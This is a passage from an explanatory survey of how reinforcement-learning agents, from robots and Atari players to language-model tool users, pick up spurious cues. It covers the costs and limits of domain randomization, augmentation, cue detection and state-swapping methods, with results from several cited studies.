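| Without clipping and cropping | 95.6% |
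| Without calibration errors | 94.5% |
| Without distance-dependent noise | 92.1% |
| Without holes from failed matches | 90.4% |
| Only simple noise and missing pixels | 43.0% |

Removing one ingredient at a time lowers performance by 2.0 to 8.5 points, and these drops add up to 27.7. Reducing the alterations to simple noise and missing pixels lowers it by 55.9. The ingredients seem to partly substitute for one another, so removing them one at a time understates their combined importance.

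Other parts of the method also mattered. The success rate was 82.0% with one critic for all kinds of terrain instead of three specialized ones, and 54.0% when the policy learned from depth images by reinforcement learning alone, with no teacher. On the real robot, the complete method succeeded in 88 of 90 trials. Both failures happened while going down stairs, where the edge of a step hides part of the next one. Sun and colleagues ran the ablations in simulation and tested only the complete method on the real robot, so how well the ablation results apply to a real robot depends on how closely the simulated camera resembles a real one.

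### Irrelevant text in an agent's observations

For an agent based on a language model, the nuisance features are text: the wording of a web page, the name of a tool, the layout of an error message. Many such agents learn by a method called GRPO, which does without a critic. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the program compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (return of this attempt − average return) / standard deviation of the returns

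If two of four attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the advantage is +1 for the successes and −1 for the failures. Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a needless step in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the task. If all four attempts follow a cue and succeed, the advantages are all zero and the comparison provides no training signal.

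Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied how this kind of training affects performance on other tasks. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, in one of four text environments at a time and tested it in the other three. In their early experiments, success rose in the training environment and fell in the others.

| Environment | Task | Information in each observation | Planning difficulty | Success in other environments |
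| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop | find a product that fits a request | high | low | medium |
| Sokoban | push a box to a target without getting stuck | high | high | high |
| ALFWorld | do household chores | low | medium | low |
| SciWorld | carry out laboratory experiments | medium | high | high |

Liu and colleagues concluded that the amount of information in the observations and the difficulty of planning mattered more than similar subject matter. Training on Sokoban led to better results in SciWorld than training on ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld looks much more like SciWorld. Four environments are too few to establish their conclusion, since the environments differ in many other ways.

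A further experiment gives stronger evidence because it deliberately changes one property. Liu and colleagues added small amounts of text irrelevant to the goal to the agent's observations during training, without changing the tasks. They report that this consistently improved success in environments not used in training. Each training run lasted 150 steps. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds and averaged the results from the last four saved versions of the model, so chance variation between runs or saved versions is less likely to explain the improvement.

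Some of the test environments left out of training in the main experiment had already been used to prepare the starting models. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues first gave it 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop. For a second starting model, they added supervised training on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the model's own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld. A good score in these environments can therefore mean that the agent forgot less rather than that it learned something more general.

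Adding irrelevant text also works differently from moving the cheese in a maze. Suppose the apple in a simulated kitchen is always on the counter. An extra sentence about a ticking clock may teach the agent to ignore irrelevant sentences, but the agent can still rely on the apple's usual place. The result supports using irrelevant text to preserve general skill, but is much weaker evidence that such text breaks a spurious correlation already present in the task.

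### Training in more than one harness

The harness, the program that formats the model's prompts, tools and history, is another source of incidental cues for agents that write software. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT team, 2026) describes models that overfit to one harness, for example to its way of calling tools or the order of its steps.

To address this, the team rewrote the names of tools, the format of their inputs and outputs, and the prompt templates, while keeping what the tools do. A model that has always opened files with "read_file" may now find the same function under another name, with its inputs in another order. The correct solution stays the same because the team scored the finished code with the repository's own tests, so it could reuse one programming task in many harnesses without changing the scoring.

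The team also added problems that occur in real use, such as missing software, commands that fail once and then work, and cut-off output. During reinforcement learning, the model also worked in several harnesses. The team removed one cue rather than varying it, deleting the version history from each repository so that the model couldn't look up the reference solution there.

This is a sensible use of the principle behind domain randomization, but the headline results don't test it. The team evaluated its model on six sets of tasks in a single harness, Claude Code. The model came first on PinchBench, which tests tool use, and second on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair. Its training also included more than 100,000 automatically built environments, filtering of poor training examples, and the merging of several specialist models, so the scores don't isolate the effect of harness variety.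 To measure that effect, the team would have to train the same model once in one harness and once in several, then compare the two versions in a harness that neither had used.

### Renamed and misdescribed tools

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the tools change after training. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained one copy by supervised learning on worked examples and another by GRPO, using 6,050 tasks that involved looking up places and doing simple calculations. Both copies continued until they had stopped improving on unchanged tools. The tests then altered the tools in several ways:

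- a new name with the same meaning, or the old name with a meaningless ending
- a random label such as "Tool_2A3D", so that only the description explains what the tool does
- a familiar name with a new description that forbids using the tool
- a familiar tool whose rule has changed, for instance from multiplying by 0.5 to multiplying by 0.1

In training, a tool's name always went with the same function, so an agent could choose tools by name without reading the descriptions. The random label tests whether the agent can manage without that cue. The forbidden tool tests reliance on the name more directly, because the name and the description now indicate different actions, and an agent that uses the tool anyway is following the name.

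Agents trained by either method performed worse when the tools changed. According to Lv and colleagues, the supervised agent relied on memorized names and sequences of steps, while the agent trained by reinforcement learning relied more on what the tools did. One plausible reason is that supervised learning rewards the model for reproducing each word of an example, including the tool's name, whereas GRPO rewards a correct final answer however the agent reaches it. But even GRPO's reward couldn't fully distinguish reliance on a tool's name from reliance on its description, because the two agreed throughout training.

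The agent trained by reinforcement learning tended not to recognize when a task had become impossible. Lv and colleagues attribute this to a reward that favours reaching an answer. If no training task calls for giving up, an agent that always keeps trying earns as much reward as one that knows when to stop. Adding impossible tasks to training would help distinguish the two only if agents were also rewarded for justified refusals.

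Lv and colleagues added altered names and faulty tool outputs to the supervised agent's training examples, and they report that this restored much of its ability to generalize. They developed this method for supervised learning, so their result doesn't show how much the same variation would help an agent trained by reward. The comparison also comes from one small model in an artificial set of tasks, and larger models may read tool descriptions more reliably.

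## Cues the designer did not anticipate, and variation that does harm

Domain randomization varies only the features the designer chooses, and image augmentation changes only what the chosen transformation alters. An agent can therefore learn a cue that the designer never thought of or varied in the wrong way. The agent's own behaviour can also create a cue that isn't among the simulator's settings. Variation can do harm when it erases information the task requires.

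### A feature that never varied

The agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun failed because the coin's position never varied in training. An opponent's behaviour can be constant in the same way. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained an agent that beat Pong's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top.

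They then made a saliency map by blurring one small region of the picture at a time and measuring how much the policy's output changed:

saliency of a region = ½ ‖ u(original picture) − u(picture with that region blurred) ‖²

While the agent was lining up its shot, the numbers that its network converts into action probabilities depended on little besides its own paddle, and blurring the ball hardly changed them. The movements of the ball and the opponent were fully predictable, so the agent could probably win by repeating a precise series of moves. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent, but they did not test it against another one.

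In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when something that was constant in training changes. They made every game of Pong start and run in the same way and added a bar at the top of the screen that counted the frames, so the count was enough to time every move. In the test, the agent first did nothing for a random number of frames while the counter stood still, so the count no longer matched the position of the ball.

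On a scale where regret is at most 1, an agent that saw the whole screen had a regret of 0.001 in training and 0.655 in the test. An agent that could not see the counter had a regret of 0.001 in both. This difference is much clearer evidence of reliance on a cue than the small gain from covering the scoreboard in Sonic.

Starting each training game at a random point would have made the counter an unreliable cue, but a designer has to think of doing this. Regret-based level selection wouldn't help if the simulator has no setting for the starting point.

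### A feature that varied together with the goal

Hüyük and colleagues also built a small maze in which the agent had to pick up a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. In training, the key and door were red when the door was at the north end of a wall, green when it was in the centre and blue when it was at the south end. All three colours appeared equally often, so a designer who checked only how much the colour varied would find nothing wrong. But the colour depended on the door's location, so an agent could use it to decide where to go.

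In the test, every key and door was grey. An agent that saw the original pictures had a regret of 0.002 in training and 0.911 in the test. A second agent saw all keys and doors as grey throughout and had zero regret in both. A third saw the colours, but a filter added false doors so that it couldn't tell which door was real. Its regret was only 0.070 in training, which shows that colour alone was nearly enough to succeed, but rose to 0.837 in the test.

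The first agent may have failed because it had never encountered grey doors, even if it had been looking for the door's location. A maze with a red door at the south end would have put colour and location in conflict and shown which one the agent followed.

Using all nine combinations of colour and location instead of three would have removed the correlation between them, but it might not have prepared the agent for grey.

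Decorations in the Pong experiment caused a similar problem. The screen showed extra images next to the game, which the program generated from the game's state using one of two formulas, picked at random for each game. An agent that saw these images but not the frame counter had a regret of 0.642 when the formulas changed, while an agent that saw only the playing field had a regret of 0.006. The decorations had varied, but both versions contained all the information on the playing field, so the agent could learn to play from either one.

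### A correlation that the agent's habits create

Suau and colleagues describe a cue that comes from the agent's own behaviour. Their main example is a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze:

1. At the start, the agent sees a green or a purple signal.
2. It has to walk to the right and enter the goal of the same colour. The matching goal earns +1, the other goal earns −1, and every step costs 0.1. The agent always sees its own location and can remember what it saw earlier.
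3. Early in training it wanders about, so it may be in the upper part of the maze after either signal. It has to remember the signal to pick the right goal.
4. Later it settles on the shortest routes, going up after a green signal and down after a purple one. Its location now reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward.

Suau and colleagues express the difference with the do-operator, which marks an intervention:

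reward at the green goal, when following the usual routes = +1

reward at the green goal, after do(location = green goal) = +1 or −1, depending on the signal

The test for this put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from the upper route to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that goes by its location then heads for the wrong goal. The return of agents trained with PPO in the icy maze rose at first, then fell as training continued and they settled into their usual routes.

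Unlike in the coloured doors case, the designer did nothing to link the two features. Neither is a nuisance feature, since the agent needs both its location and the signal. A designer who checked the simulator's settings would find no correlation, because it exists only in the trained agent's behaviour.

The remedies that Suau and colleagues tried all give the learning algorithm more varied experience. PPO learns only from experience collected by its latest policy, whereas DQN, another standard algorithm, learns from a store of past experience that can include the agent's early exploration. DQN kept performing well in the icy maze with a store of 100,000 steps, but its performance fell with a store of 10,000, which soon held little except the usual routes. Making the agent take a random action 10% of the time solved the problem even with the small store. PPO also coped with the ice when random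 actions replaced 20% of its choices during training.

Random actions also helped in a second maze, where the agent's usual route stayed in the top row and a diversion then forced it into the bottom row. They did not help in a third maze, Key2Door, where the agent must collect a key near its starting point before it opens a door at the far end of a corridor. The agent sees only its location. In training it always has the key by the time it nears the door, so it can stop keeping track of the key. In the test it starts near the door without the key.

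Random actions probably failed here because they seldom take an agent that far down the corridor without the key. Starting some episodes near the door would create the missing situation directly, but the designer would have to know which situation was missing.

These are very simple worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how often the problem arises in realistic ones. Adding more noise isn't a general solution either, because enough noise changes which behaviour is best.

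### Variation that erases what the task needs

If a robot must fetch the red one of two blocks, colour jitter can hide which block is red, much as grayscale hides which key is red.

The closest experiment is in *Don't Touch What Matters* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which used random overlay rather than colour jitter. A simulated robot arm had to reach a red brick or push it to a white mark. The paper compared DrQ's small shifts, SVEA's overlaid photographs, and its own method, TLDA, which overlays the photograph only on pixels that have little effect on the policy. The table shows returns in the training scene and with the platform in a new colour.

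| Method | Reach: training scene | Reach: new platform | Push: training scene | Push: new platform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DrQ | 136 | 0.8 | 141 | 4 |
| SVEA | 49 | 24 | 42 | 34 |
| TLDA | 124 | 89 | 109 | 95 |

SVEA earned about a third of DrQ's return in the training scene, possibly because the photographs made the red brick hard to find. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training more generally, and their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. SVEA's results also varied so much between runs that the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

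TLDA works in much the same way as the saliency map for Pong, but during training. For a pixel in row i and column j, it blurs the surrounding area and calculates

K_ij = change in the policy's output / change in the picture

It then builds the altered picture as

new picture = M · original + (1 − M) · overlaid picture

where M is 1 for pixels whose K is at or above the average for the picture, and 0 for the rest. Suppose the picture has four regions, with K values of 0.9 for the brick and 0.1 for each of the others. The average is 0.3, so the brick stays as it was and the photograph covers everything else.

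Yuan and colleagues tried protecting randomly chosen patches instead. This did worse than TLDA, so the benefit doesn't come simply from altering less of the picture. In a driving simulator, agents trained with TLDA drove 100 metres without a collision in 7.6% to 18% of attempts under four new kinds of weather, compared with 1.2% to 8.8% for SVEA. Both did far worse than in the training weather, where TLDA succeeded in 52% of attempts and SVEA in 49%.

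Their theoretical argument adds little. It limits how far the altered picture can change the value of an action:

| Q(s, a) − Q(f(s), a) | ≤ 2 r_max (K · d + 1) / (1 − γ)

Here f(s) is the altered picture, r_max is the largest possible reward, K is the policy's largest sensitivity and d is the largest change to a picture. All values lie between −r_max / (1 − γ) and r_max / (1 − γ), so two values can differ by at most 2 r_max / (1 − γ). The bound is at least this large for every policy.

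TLDA also has a weakness when the agent already follows an incidental cue. The designer doesn't have to specify which pixels matter because the method measures which ones affect the current policy's actions, but these may not be the ones the task requires. If an agent playing Sonic uses the timer, blurring the timer changes the agent's actions, so TLDA would tend to protect the timer from alteration. Yuan and colleagues did not test a case like this.

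### Whether broad variation catches unlisted cues

Because a designer's list of cues may be incomplete, one approach is to vary as much as possible and hope that this disturbs unlisted cues too. Some evidence supports this. Random actions broke the habit in the Frozen T-Maze, although no setting controlled the habit itself. Training on unrealistic textures also prepared Tobin and colleagues' object detector for real materials.

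But varying many features did not make up for holding an important one constant. That detector still did badly in cluttered scenes when its training images had no clutter, and Peng and colleagues' robot arm did much worse when puck friction was fixed during training.

Broad variation seems to help only if it happens to break the particular link the agent relies on. Random actions take an agent off its usual route, so they can weaken a cue that depends on the route, but they can't show a mouse white cheese if the simulator contains only yellow cheese. The designer needs a good idea of where cues might come from, but doesn't need to name the exact cue.

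### Looking for cues in a trained agent

A designer can also search for cues after training. Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can find them. They trained agents to copy an expert player's moves in Atari games. A row of pixels at the top of each frame showed the expert's most likely move for one group of agents and was random for the control group. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. Saliency maps showed a clear difference between the groups in all three games tested.

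The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The share who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1%. Even with the maps, 25.8% chose the agent that had learned from the hints.

This was an easy case for a saliency map because the hint pixels had a fixed place, separate from the rest of the game, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. A goal's usual location, by contrast, has no pixels of its own. In CoinRun, the coin sits next to the wall at the end of the level, so a map that highlights that area doesn't show whether the agent is heading for the coin or the wall. Given the doubts that Atrey and colleagues raised about saliency maps, they are best used to suggest cues for further tests. The designer still has to recognize that the highlighted area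 shouldn't matter.

A more direct test changes one feature and measures how the agent responds. Suau and colleagues did this in the Frozen T-Maze by swapping the green signal for purple in the agent's record of past observations and leaving everything else in the record unchanged:

response = KL[ π(· | record with green signal) ‖ π(· | record with purple signal) ]

At first the signal had almost no effect on the agent's actions. After 10,000 training steps, it strongly affected the action just before the goals, where the agent has to choose between them. By 100,000 steps, it affected the agent's actions only at the start of its route. This confirms that the agent had stopped using the signal after setting off, as the falling return on ice had suggested.

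The test works only if the designer can name the feature and change it separately. It can also miss a cue that has a substitute. If an agent can follow either the clock or the clouds in Sonic, changing the clock alone may have little effect.

Hüyük and colleagues ask a different question: whether an agent failed to pick out the necessary information or picked it out and used it badly. They divide the network into its encoder, ρ, and a decision policy, π, which turns the encoder's features into actions. For an agent with parts ρ₀ and π₀, they define

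recognition regret = max V(ρ, π) − max V(ρ₀, π)

decision regret = max V(ρ₀, π) − V(ρ₀, π₀)

V is the expected return. The first maximum is over all encoders and decision policies. The second is over decision policies only, with the agent's encoder held fixed. Recognition regret is therefore the return the agent loses because of its encoder, and decision regret is the rest of the loss.

To estimate them for a test environment, they freeze the trained encoder, retrain only the decision policy there, and compare the resulting agent with the original and with one trained entirely in the test environment.

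| Agent | Total regret | Recognition regret | Decision regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze, sees everything | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Maze, sees false doors as well as the real one | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| Pong with new starts, sees everything | 0.655 | 0.003 | 0.652 |
| Pong with new starts, sees only the counter | 0.954 | 0.737 | 0.217 |

In Pong, the encoder of the agent that saw everything still supplied enough information to play well, and retraining the decision policy removed nearly all the regret. The agent that saw only the counter could not improve as much, because the count doesn't show where the ball is after a new start. In the second and fourth rows, the researchers deliberately hid the necessary information, so those rows mainly show that the measure works as intended.

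Hüyük and colleagues also used the measure to choose a repair. The regret of the maze agent that saw everything was mostly decision regret, which they took to mean that its encoder kept too much irrelevant detail, so they reduced the encoder's output from 64 channels. Decision regret fell, but recognition regret rose because the smaller encoder relied on the colour of the door instead, and total regret did not improve.

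The measure is useful for finding out why an agent failed, but much less useful for discovering an unknown cue, because it needs a test environment that already differs in the suspect feature and is available for training. A designer who has such an environment could also add it to the original training levels.

### Swapping parts of the state

Training can also break correlations without a list of cues, by recombining what the agent has already experienced. *Seeing is not Believing* uses the example of a car that learns to drive when traffic is heavy by day and light by night. Its method, RSC-SAC, works on states given as lists of numbers rather than pictures. It picks one number from a recorded state at random and replaces it with the corresponding number from another record. It chooses the record k with the highest value of

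(difference in the chosen number)² / (sum of squared differences in the other numbers)

Suppose a daytime record has a brightness of 0.9, a traffic density of 0.8 and a speed of 0.5, and the method is about to replace the brightness:

| Other record | Brightness | Traffic | Speed | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Night | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.64 / 0.36 ≈ 1.8 |
| Dusk | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.01 = 25 |

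The method takes the brightness from the dusk record, so the new state has heavy traffic at dusk. If the night record were the only one available, the new state would have heavy traffic at night, which the car had never encountered.

The recorded reward and next state may no longer fit the new state, the same mismatch as with the cheese painted into a recorded frame. RSC-SAC therefore trains a model to predict both. The model includes a causal graph, a table of which inputs affect which outputs, and it learns by reducing

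(error in next state)² + (error in reward)² + λ · (size of the graph)

The last term pushes the model to drop unnecessary inputs. The agent then learns from a mixture of real and generated records.

The researchers built eight driving and robot-arm tasks in which a correlation present in training changed in the test. In the first four tasks below, a relevant feature was correlated with an irrelevant one. In the other four, both correlated features were relevant, such as the positions of a door and its handle. The scores are rewards in the changed environment, scaled so that the ordinary agent's reward in the training environment is 1.

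| Task | Ordinary agent | Random noise added to states | RSC-SAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Car type | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| Lift | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Behaviour | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.47 | 1.04 |
| Stack | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Door | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.91 |

Gaussian noise did slightly worse on average than no defence. It makes each number less precise, but heavy traffic still coincides with daytime. This is further evidence against relying on broad variation to disrupt a cue by accident.

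Each part of RSC-SAC contributed. In the Behaviour task, the score fell from 1.02 to 0.66 without the swaps and to 0.51 without the causal graph. It fell to 0.41 when the method swapped numbers but kept the recorded reward and next state, so the mismatch was harmful. Penalizing an ordinary agent for using many inputs helped with irrelevant features but not when both features were relevant, because the agent then can't ignore either one.

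The results are strong, but the researchers designed the tasks around the kind of correlation that their method breaks. The method can also fail when a correlation is perfect. If the cheese is always in the corner, a model can predict the reward equally well from the mouse reaching the cheese or reaching the corner. The penalty on graph size favours fewer inputs, but it doesn't ensure that the model keeps the right ones. If the model keeps the corner, it will predict a reward there even after a swap has moved the cheese.

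Swapping can also break a true connection. If a gripper is holding a block, replacing the block's height leaves the block in mid-air. The paper acknowledges this problem. Performance was good when 20% to 70% of the records contained swaps, but fell sharply above 80%.

The designer doesn't need to specify which correlations are spurious for RSC-SAC, but must still describe the world as a list of separate features that includes the cue. The researchers tested it only on short lists. A camera image has no single number for brightness or for the position of a door handle, so the method would first need another program to extract these features.

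## What variation costs in samples, computation and performance

Variation can be expensive even when it leaves the task intact. It can raise four separate costs:

- simulated experience, the number of steps the agent needs in the simulator
- real-world data, such as the trials engineers run on a robot to find out which settings to simulate
- computation per update
- final performance in any single setting, compared with an agent trained for that setting alone

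Designers can often reduce one of these drawbacks by accepting more of another. For example, OpenAI's policy for turning a block with a robotic hand needed about 100 simulated years of experience with randomization, compared with three without it, but the policy then worked on the real hand without any training on it.

### Why mild augmentation saves experience

RAD and DrQ, both from 2020, used mild augmentation to learn control tasks from images in fewer simulated steps. Their agents reuse each stored record many times, so the critic can memorize exact pixels. DrQ randomly shifts each frame by up to four pixels, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 possible positions. The recorded action and reward fit all of them, so the critic gets more varied training from the same experience. *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Jiang and Weng, 2024) describes random shift as one of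 the best transformations for speeding up learning, and random overlay as helpful for generalization.

They also reran RAD and DrQ, along with an intermediate version called RAD+. The table shows how much the critic's targets and loss varied with the random shift while a simulated walker learned to run.

| Method | Copies of current / next picture | Spread of targets | Spread of critic loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
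| RAD | 1 / 1 | 0.321 | 0.772 |
| RAD+ | 2 / 1 | 0.234 | 0.271 |
| DrQ | 2 / 2 | 0.225 | 0.358 |
| DrQ with two added penalties | 2 / 2 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

Most of DrQ's improvement over RAD came from adding a second augmented copy of the current image. Averaging the target over two augmented copies of the next image made little further difference, and DrQ-v2 dropped it.

Every extra copy has to pass through the network, so these methods save simulated steps by doing more computation per update. With a VLA, even one altered copy means a second forward pass through a very large model. The penalties in the last row add more work. One makes the policy respond alike to differently altered copies, and the other, called tangent prop, pushes the critic towards

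∂Q( f(o, τ), a ) / ∂τ = 0

where τ is the size of the transformation, such as the distance of a shift. The value of an action should then stay the same as the picture moves. Adding both penalties to SVEA's training raised the average return in front of difficult video backgrounds from 475 to 547 over five tasks, although results varied widely between runs.

### Why strong augmentation can need more experience

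SVEA keeps strong transformations out of the critic's target because its designers expected them to make the target too noisy. Hu and colleagues tested this by putting random convolution into the target and measuring the average squared difference between the targets and the returns the agent later earned.

| Training steps | Error, convolution in target | Error, no convolution in target |
| --- | --- | --- |
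| 100,000 | 52.9 | 77.4 |
| 300,000 | 54.2 | 50.4 |
| 500,000 | 55.4 | 28.8 |

The targets were noisier with convolution, ending with a variance of 1.31 compared with 0.80 without it, but both are small beside average targets of around 200. The larger problem was that the targets stayed inaccurate. Their error hardly changed during training with convolution, whereas it fell by almost two thirds without it.

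Hu and colleagues argue that the network needs more updates to learn to treat all forms of random convolution alike because there are infinitely many of them, whereas a small shift has a limited number. Four updates per training step improved the results, which supports this explanation. The extra updates need no more simulated experience, but they roughly quadruple the computation used for learning.

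An image transformation can look drastic to a person without being hard for the network. After 100,000 steps in a walking task, Hu and colleagues compared the features that the actor's encoder produced for two altered versions of the same frame. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction, was 0.998 for blurring, 0.91 for random overlay, 0.85 for random convolution and 0.54 for rotation. Blurring and overlay did no harm in the target, while convolution and rotation slowed learning unless the agent made extra updates.

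This may help explain why altering the target was so harmful in Almuzairee and colleagues' experiments, where the transformations included rotations. The similarity score is an early check that takes little computation, but its value on one walking task is weak evidence about which transformations will be hard on other tasks.

Pham and colleagues note that augmented images vary far more than the originals, so the agent has to learn from a wider range of inputs. Their depth-guided mask reduces this variation by hiding pixels that don't matter to the task. They also point out that an earlier method adds computation even after training, because the robot has to run a large segmentation model to find the relevant objects whenever it acts.

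### Uneven performance across settings

An agent trained in randomized environments may have a good average return and still do badly in particular settings. Mehta and colleagues found that uniform sampling produced policies whose performance varied widely, both in simulation and on real robot arms. On the real arms, they tested five separately trained policies per condition, each on 25 random goals.

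Constantly mixing easy and hard settings may cause an agent to learn a useful behaviour and then lose it. In one simulated task, a puck kept sliding after a push in only about a quarter of the training environments. Agents trained on uniformly sampled environments got better at handling a sliding puck early in training, then got worse.

Active domain randomization was more consistent but needed more simulated experience. Mehta and colleagues gave every method a million steps in randomized environments, and their own method used additional steps in the reference environment. Reusing the trained samplers can offset some of this extra simulation. In the spacecraft-landing task, a new agent trained with them coped with varied engine strengths even better than the first agent had, although it learned the default setting more slowly.

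When only appearance varies, an agent can avoid most of this unevenness without acting in the randomized scenes at all. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, train the agent in one version of the environment and minimize

loss = L_RL + λ · E_s E_φ [ ‖ f(s) − f(φ(s)) ‖² ]

Here L_RL is the loss of the ordinary learning algorithm, φ is a randomly chosen change of appearance, f(s) is the output of the network's last hidden layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step the simulator renders the scene twice, once normally and once with a different background colour, and the penalty grows with the difference between the network's features for the two images. As in image augmentation, the agent acts only on the normal image. The penalty adds a second rendering and a second pass through the network.

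The first test was balancing a pole on a cart. One agent trained only on a white background, a second on randomized backgrounds, and a third on a white background with the penalty. When the backgrounds covered an eighth of all possible colours, the randomized agent learned more slowly than the other two. When they covered half, it also ended with a worse policy. The agent trained with the penalty learned about as fast as the ordinary agent in both cases.

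Slaoui and colleagues showed each trained agent the same situations against different backgrounds and measured how much its value estimates varied. The standard deviation was 10.1 for the ordinary agent, 6.2 for the randomized agent and 3.7 for the agent trained with the penalty. In a car-racing game with backgrounds of any colour, the randomized agent failed to learn, while agents trained with the penalty drove well on a wide range of backgrounds.

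All the pole-balancing agents had the same number of training steps and the same hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). The comparison is therefore good evidence that randomization is less efficient, but it doesn't show that a randomized agent would still fail with more training. The penalty also didn't remove the need for a wide range of training backgrounds, since both the randomized agent and the agent trained with the penalty did poorly on greys darker than any background used in training.

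Slaoui and colleagues justify the penalty with a limit on how much the return can differ between two versions of a scene:

| return₁ − return₂ | ≤ 2 r_max · K · d / (1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest possible reward, d is the largest difference between the two versions of any picture, and K is the policy's sensitivity to such differences. The product K · d limits how far the action probabilities can change. If γ is 0.99, the formula says something useful only when K · d is below 0.01, because two returns can never differ by more than 2 r_max / (1 − γ) anyway. It gives a reason to make the policy less sensitive, but it can't predict the return of a typical agent.

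Like image augmentation, the penalty can't replace levels in which the cheese moves.

### How much real data a controller needs

Engineers often use measurements from the real system to decide what to simulate. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, ask how many real trials this takes in a standard problem from control theory, the linear quadratic regulator. The system's state x changes according to

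x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + noise

where u is the control input, such as a motor force. The controller is a fixed matrix K with u = Kx, and it should keep both the state and the effort small by minimizing the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q and R set how much each counts.

Nobody knows A and B exactly. The engineers run N trials with random inputs, estimate both matrices by least squares, and calculate a confidence region, a set of systems that very probably includes the real one. Fujinami and colleagues compare three ways to design K from this information:

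- Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact and finds the best controller for it.
- Robust control minimizes the largest excess cost over the whole confidence region. Excess cost is the cost above that of the best controller for the same system, so this is a form of minimax regret.
- Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over systems drawn from the confidence region with equal probability.

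For large N, and leaving out constant factors, their upper bounds on the excess cost in the real system are:

| Method | Excess cost is at most of order |
| --- | --- |
| Certainty equivalence | (sum of the eigenvalues of M) / N |
| Domain randomization | (sum of the eigenvalues of M) / N |
| Robust control | (number of unknowns · norm of M) / N |

The matrix M combines how uncertain each unknown number is after one trial with how much an error in it harms the controller. If there are three unknowns and M is diagonal with entries 10, 1 and 1, the entries sum to 12, while three times the norm, which here is the largest entry, is 30. Robust control has the larger bound because it prepares for the worst error in every direction. Earlier work had shown that no method can improve on the rate in the first two rows, so randomization is as efficient as possible when data are plentiful, apart from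 a constant factor. Fujinami and colleagues haven't proved that robust control is slower, but it was slower in their simulations.

This result depends on choosing the distribution well. For a distribution centred on the estimate, their bound has the form

excess cost ≤ 8 · (sum of the eigenvalues of M) / N + 2 tr(V H) + smaller terms

where V describes the spread of the randomized systems, H measures how much errors in the estimate harm the controller, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term shrinks as data accumulate, but the second shrinks only if the engineers also narrow the range. The confidence region does this automatically, since its width falls roughly as 1/√N. A range that someone picks once and never revises keeps the second term at its original size.

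When data are scarce, certainty equivalence can fail completely. Fujinami and colleagues give a one-state example in which the true A is 1.05, B is 1 and the estimate of A is 1.01. The best controller for the estimated system is K = −0.0424. It multiplies the state of that system by 1.01 − 0.0424 = 0.9676 at each step, so the state shrinks toward zero. In the real system, the multiplier is 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076, so a small disturbance doubles about every 92 steps and the long-run cost is infinite. Robust control avoids this if its confidence region includes the true value, because it must stabilize every system in that region.

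Randomization offers similar protection here. If A varies from 0.95 to 1.07, a controller that leaves the system unstable over even a small part of that range has an infinite average cost. K therefore has to be below −0.07, which also makes the real system stable.

In simulations, robust control and randomization both needed fewer trials than certainty equivalence to stabilize a system with three states. Fujinami and colleagues can prove an advantage with few data only for robust control, and only for some systems, because they can't rule out that a randomized controller does very badly near the real system while doing well elsewhere in the range.

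The theorems cover only linear systems whose state the controller observes directly. Fujinami and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated pendulum, which isn't linear. Randomization did better than certainty equivalence with few data, and the two methods improved at the same rate as data increased. One pendulum is modest evidence that the result carries over to robots. The theory also assumes that some choice of A and B describes the real system exactly. Roboticists often randomize because their simulator is wrong in ways that no setting can fix, a case Fujinami and colleagues leave open.

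### When the range is too wide

A policy without memory has to compromise between the settings it can't tell apart. Suppose the right push is −w on a slippery floor and +w on a rough floor, and the loss is the squared error. If both floors are equally common, the best single push is 0. Its loss is w² on each floor, so it does worse on both than a policy trained for that floor alone. If the right push is instead spread evenly between −w and +w, the average loss of the best single push is w²/3, and doubling the range quadruples that loss.

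More training can't remove this loss, because the compromise is already the best a policy without memory can do. A robust way of moving can also be slower than a specialized one even when it works everywhere, which may be why randomization slowed the Laikago robot's trot. Randomizing colour over a wide range requires no such compromise, so a poor result in some colours means the agent hasn't finished learning.

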